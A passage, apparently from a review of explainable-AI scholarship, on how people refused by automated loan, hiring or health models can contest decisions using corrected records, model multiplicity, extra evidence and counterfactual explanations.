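Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, each based on standards the bank already accepts. The simplest is a false entry in the file. If the applicant in the loan example can prove that she missed one payment instead of two, the bank should approve her, unless it is willing to call its own model unreliable. She needs to see the facts the bank used and run the model on corrected ones, but she doesn't need a ranking of the facts by importance.

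She could also ask what other, equally good models from the same data and procedure would have decided. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 30 would approve her while 70 would refuse. If she should have been approved, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she should have been refused, 30 are wrong. In general,

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

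which is at least 30% here. This is not the probability that her refusal was wrong. The bank has already chosen a model that refused her, and if refusal is the right decision, all 70 models that refused her are right. The figure shows instead that the procedure is unreliable in her case, so the bank can't defend the refusal just by pointing to the model's overall accuracy.

Such cases may be common. In Thackshanaramana's comparison of five models, at least one gave a different decision from the others in roughly a third of the test cases, although those models were of different types. Even a unanimous result wouldn't prove the refusal right, because 100 models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's features, which would make it harder to pick models that all refuse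 the applicant.

The third kind of evidence is information the model never considered. A student accused of cheating by software could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a refused borrower might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average with extra information than without it. However, the proof assumes that the model has this information for everybody, favourable or not. An applicant will submit only what helps her, so the bank has reason to discount it. The bank has also never used job contracts as a feature, so it has no model for judging hers and she has to persuade a person.

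Providing all this evidence costs money, and access to the model could reveal business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that automating a decision may be questionable if the organisation can't provide it. They argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to this evidence. They leave open who should supply it and mediate when the bank and the applicant have opposing interests, a situation Bordt and colleagues consider typical.

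### How far counterfactuals help

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were more hopeful in 2017, writing that "counterfactuals could be helpful for contesting decisions" (quoted in Huang and Grote). Their claim assumes that people can use information about the key factors behind a decision to challenge it. Huang and Grote test the claim against three kinds of mistake and find that it holds only if people receive the right counterfactual.

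Huang and Grote ask less of the evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They require evidence strong enough to make the bank review a decision (a triggering standard), but not strong enough to reverse it (an overturn standard). The absurd advice to borrow 38 marks more could reasonably trigger a review, even though it couldn't overturn the refusal. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to.

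Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. Suppose an employer's model rejects an applicant but would have offered him an interview if he were white and everything else were the same. He has a strong complaint, even if he doesn't know whether he was the best candidate. Huang and Grote add that it shouldn't matter whether a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview. Race also doesn't have to be the main reason for the rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

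Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose software used personality tests to screen applicants. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness caused the poor result and had little to do with how well he could do the job.

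False entries raise a different problem, because a counterfactual may not reveal them. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the error if the counterfactual mentioned that ratio, but it might mention something else. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Their hardest example concerns a model that is accurate for most people but wrong about one. It predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and according to a counterfactual explanation, it would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. If he knows enough medicine, he can argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. Even then, showing that the model's reason is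 bad wouldn't show that its prediction is wrong, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own counterfactuals and test several of them on the model. This would stop the bank from selecting only convenient ones, and people could use what they know about their own lives. But someone who wants to rule out discrimination also has to test combinations of features, because a model might treat a white woman and a Black man fairly yet discriminate against a Black woman. With k protected features and one alternative value for each, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible tests, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

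The bank would also have to limit the number of tests, partly because people could otherwise infer private information about others. Huang and Grote suggest having case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help people decide what to ask. This would be expensive, and they acknowledge that well-off applicants may be best placed to use what they learn to game the system. They describe counterfactuals as easy for lay people to understand, but only about half of Xuan and colleagues' participants correctly identified the effect of the change a counterfactual described, which strengthens the case for human help.

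### If every method gave the same list

The refused loan applicant might want to understand the list an explanation method gives her, check it, or use it to contest the refusal or change the outcome. If all methods gave her the same list, that would help much more with some of these aims than with others.

Her understanding would improve a little, because she would no longer risk mistaking a slope for a share of her score. But Xuan and colleagues' participants misread accurate explanations even when nothing conflicted with them. Most of this difficulty comes from what people infer, so a clear statement of what the list doesn't show would probably help more than agreement between methods.

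Disagreement between the lists does more harm when she tries to check the decision, because the order of a list affects which documents she looks at first. The bank can prevent most of this harm by giving her all the facts it used, and it doesn't need to decide which list is right to do so. Even if the lists agreed, she couldn't check that they matched the model without access to it.

Agreement between explanations would help her least when she contests the refusal, because even an undisputed list of reasons wouldn't show whether the model's estimate was right. Disagreement between explanations matters here mainly because it lets a bank choose one that omits an unlawful reason, such as her sex. The refusal stands however the methods rank her features. Disagreement between models can help her, because if an equally good model would have approved her, she can ask the bank to justify using the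 one that refused her.

If the applicant wants to change the outcome and treats the list as a plan, disagreement between explanations is a problem, because different lists would lead her to work on different things. The bank can avoid this by running the model on the change she has in mind and telling her the result. She would still have to be able to make that change, and the bank might have a new model by the time she reapplied.
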